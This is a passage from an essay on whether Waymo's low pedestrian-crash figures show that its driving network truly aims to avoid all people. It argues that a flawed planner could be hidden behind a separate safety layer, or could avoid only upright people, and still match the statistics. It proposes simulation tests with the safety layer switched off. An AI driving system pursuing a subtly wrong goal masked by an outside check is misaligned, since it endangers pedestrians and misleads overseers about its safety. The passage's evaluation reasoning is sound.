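These numbers are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are good at avoiding pedestrians on the roads where they drive. But they reflect the whole service, including the maps, the separate safety layer and Waymo's choice of where to operate. If the driving network sometimes planned a path through a person and the safety layer always blocked it, the crash rate would be just as low. Waymo could help settle this by publishing how often the safety layer rejects a path because of a pedestrian.

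Even if the safety layer never had to act, the crash rate would be compatible with more than one goal. In a made-up example, one fleet avoids all people and another avoids only people who are upright. If a car meets someone lying in its path once every 50 million miles, each fleet would meet about five such people in 271 million miles. If the first fleet had seven pedestrian injury crashes, the second would have the same seven plus those five. Its twelve crashes would still be 87% fewer than the 93 expected for human drivers, and chance could explain the difference between seven and twelve.

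More miles would make the total more precise without showing which goal produced it. Reading the individual crash reports would help much more, because a reader would notice if five of the twelve crashes involved people on the ground. But there are no reports on situations that have never come up.

Nor does one crash show that a network lacks the goal, since the Santa Monica car may only have observed the girl too late.

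Waymo could test for the difference in simulation. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that generates camera and lidar data so that the driving network can practise rare situations. The company could use it to recreate the earlier choice between a fallen person and a bin, and switch off the safety layer to see which way the network steers.
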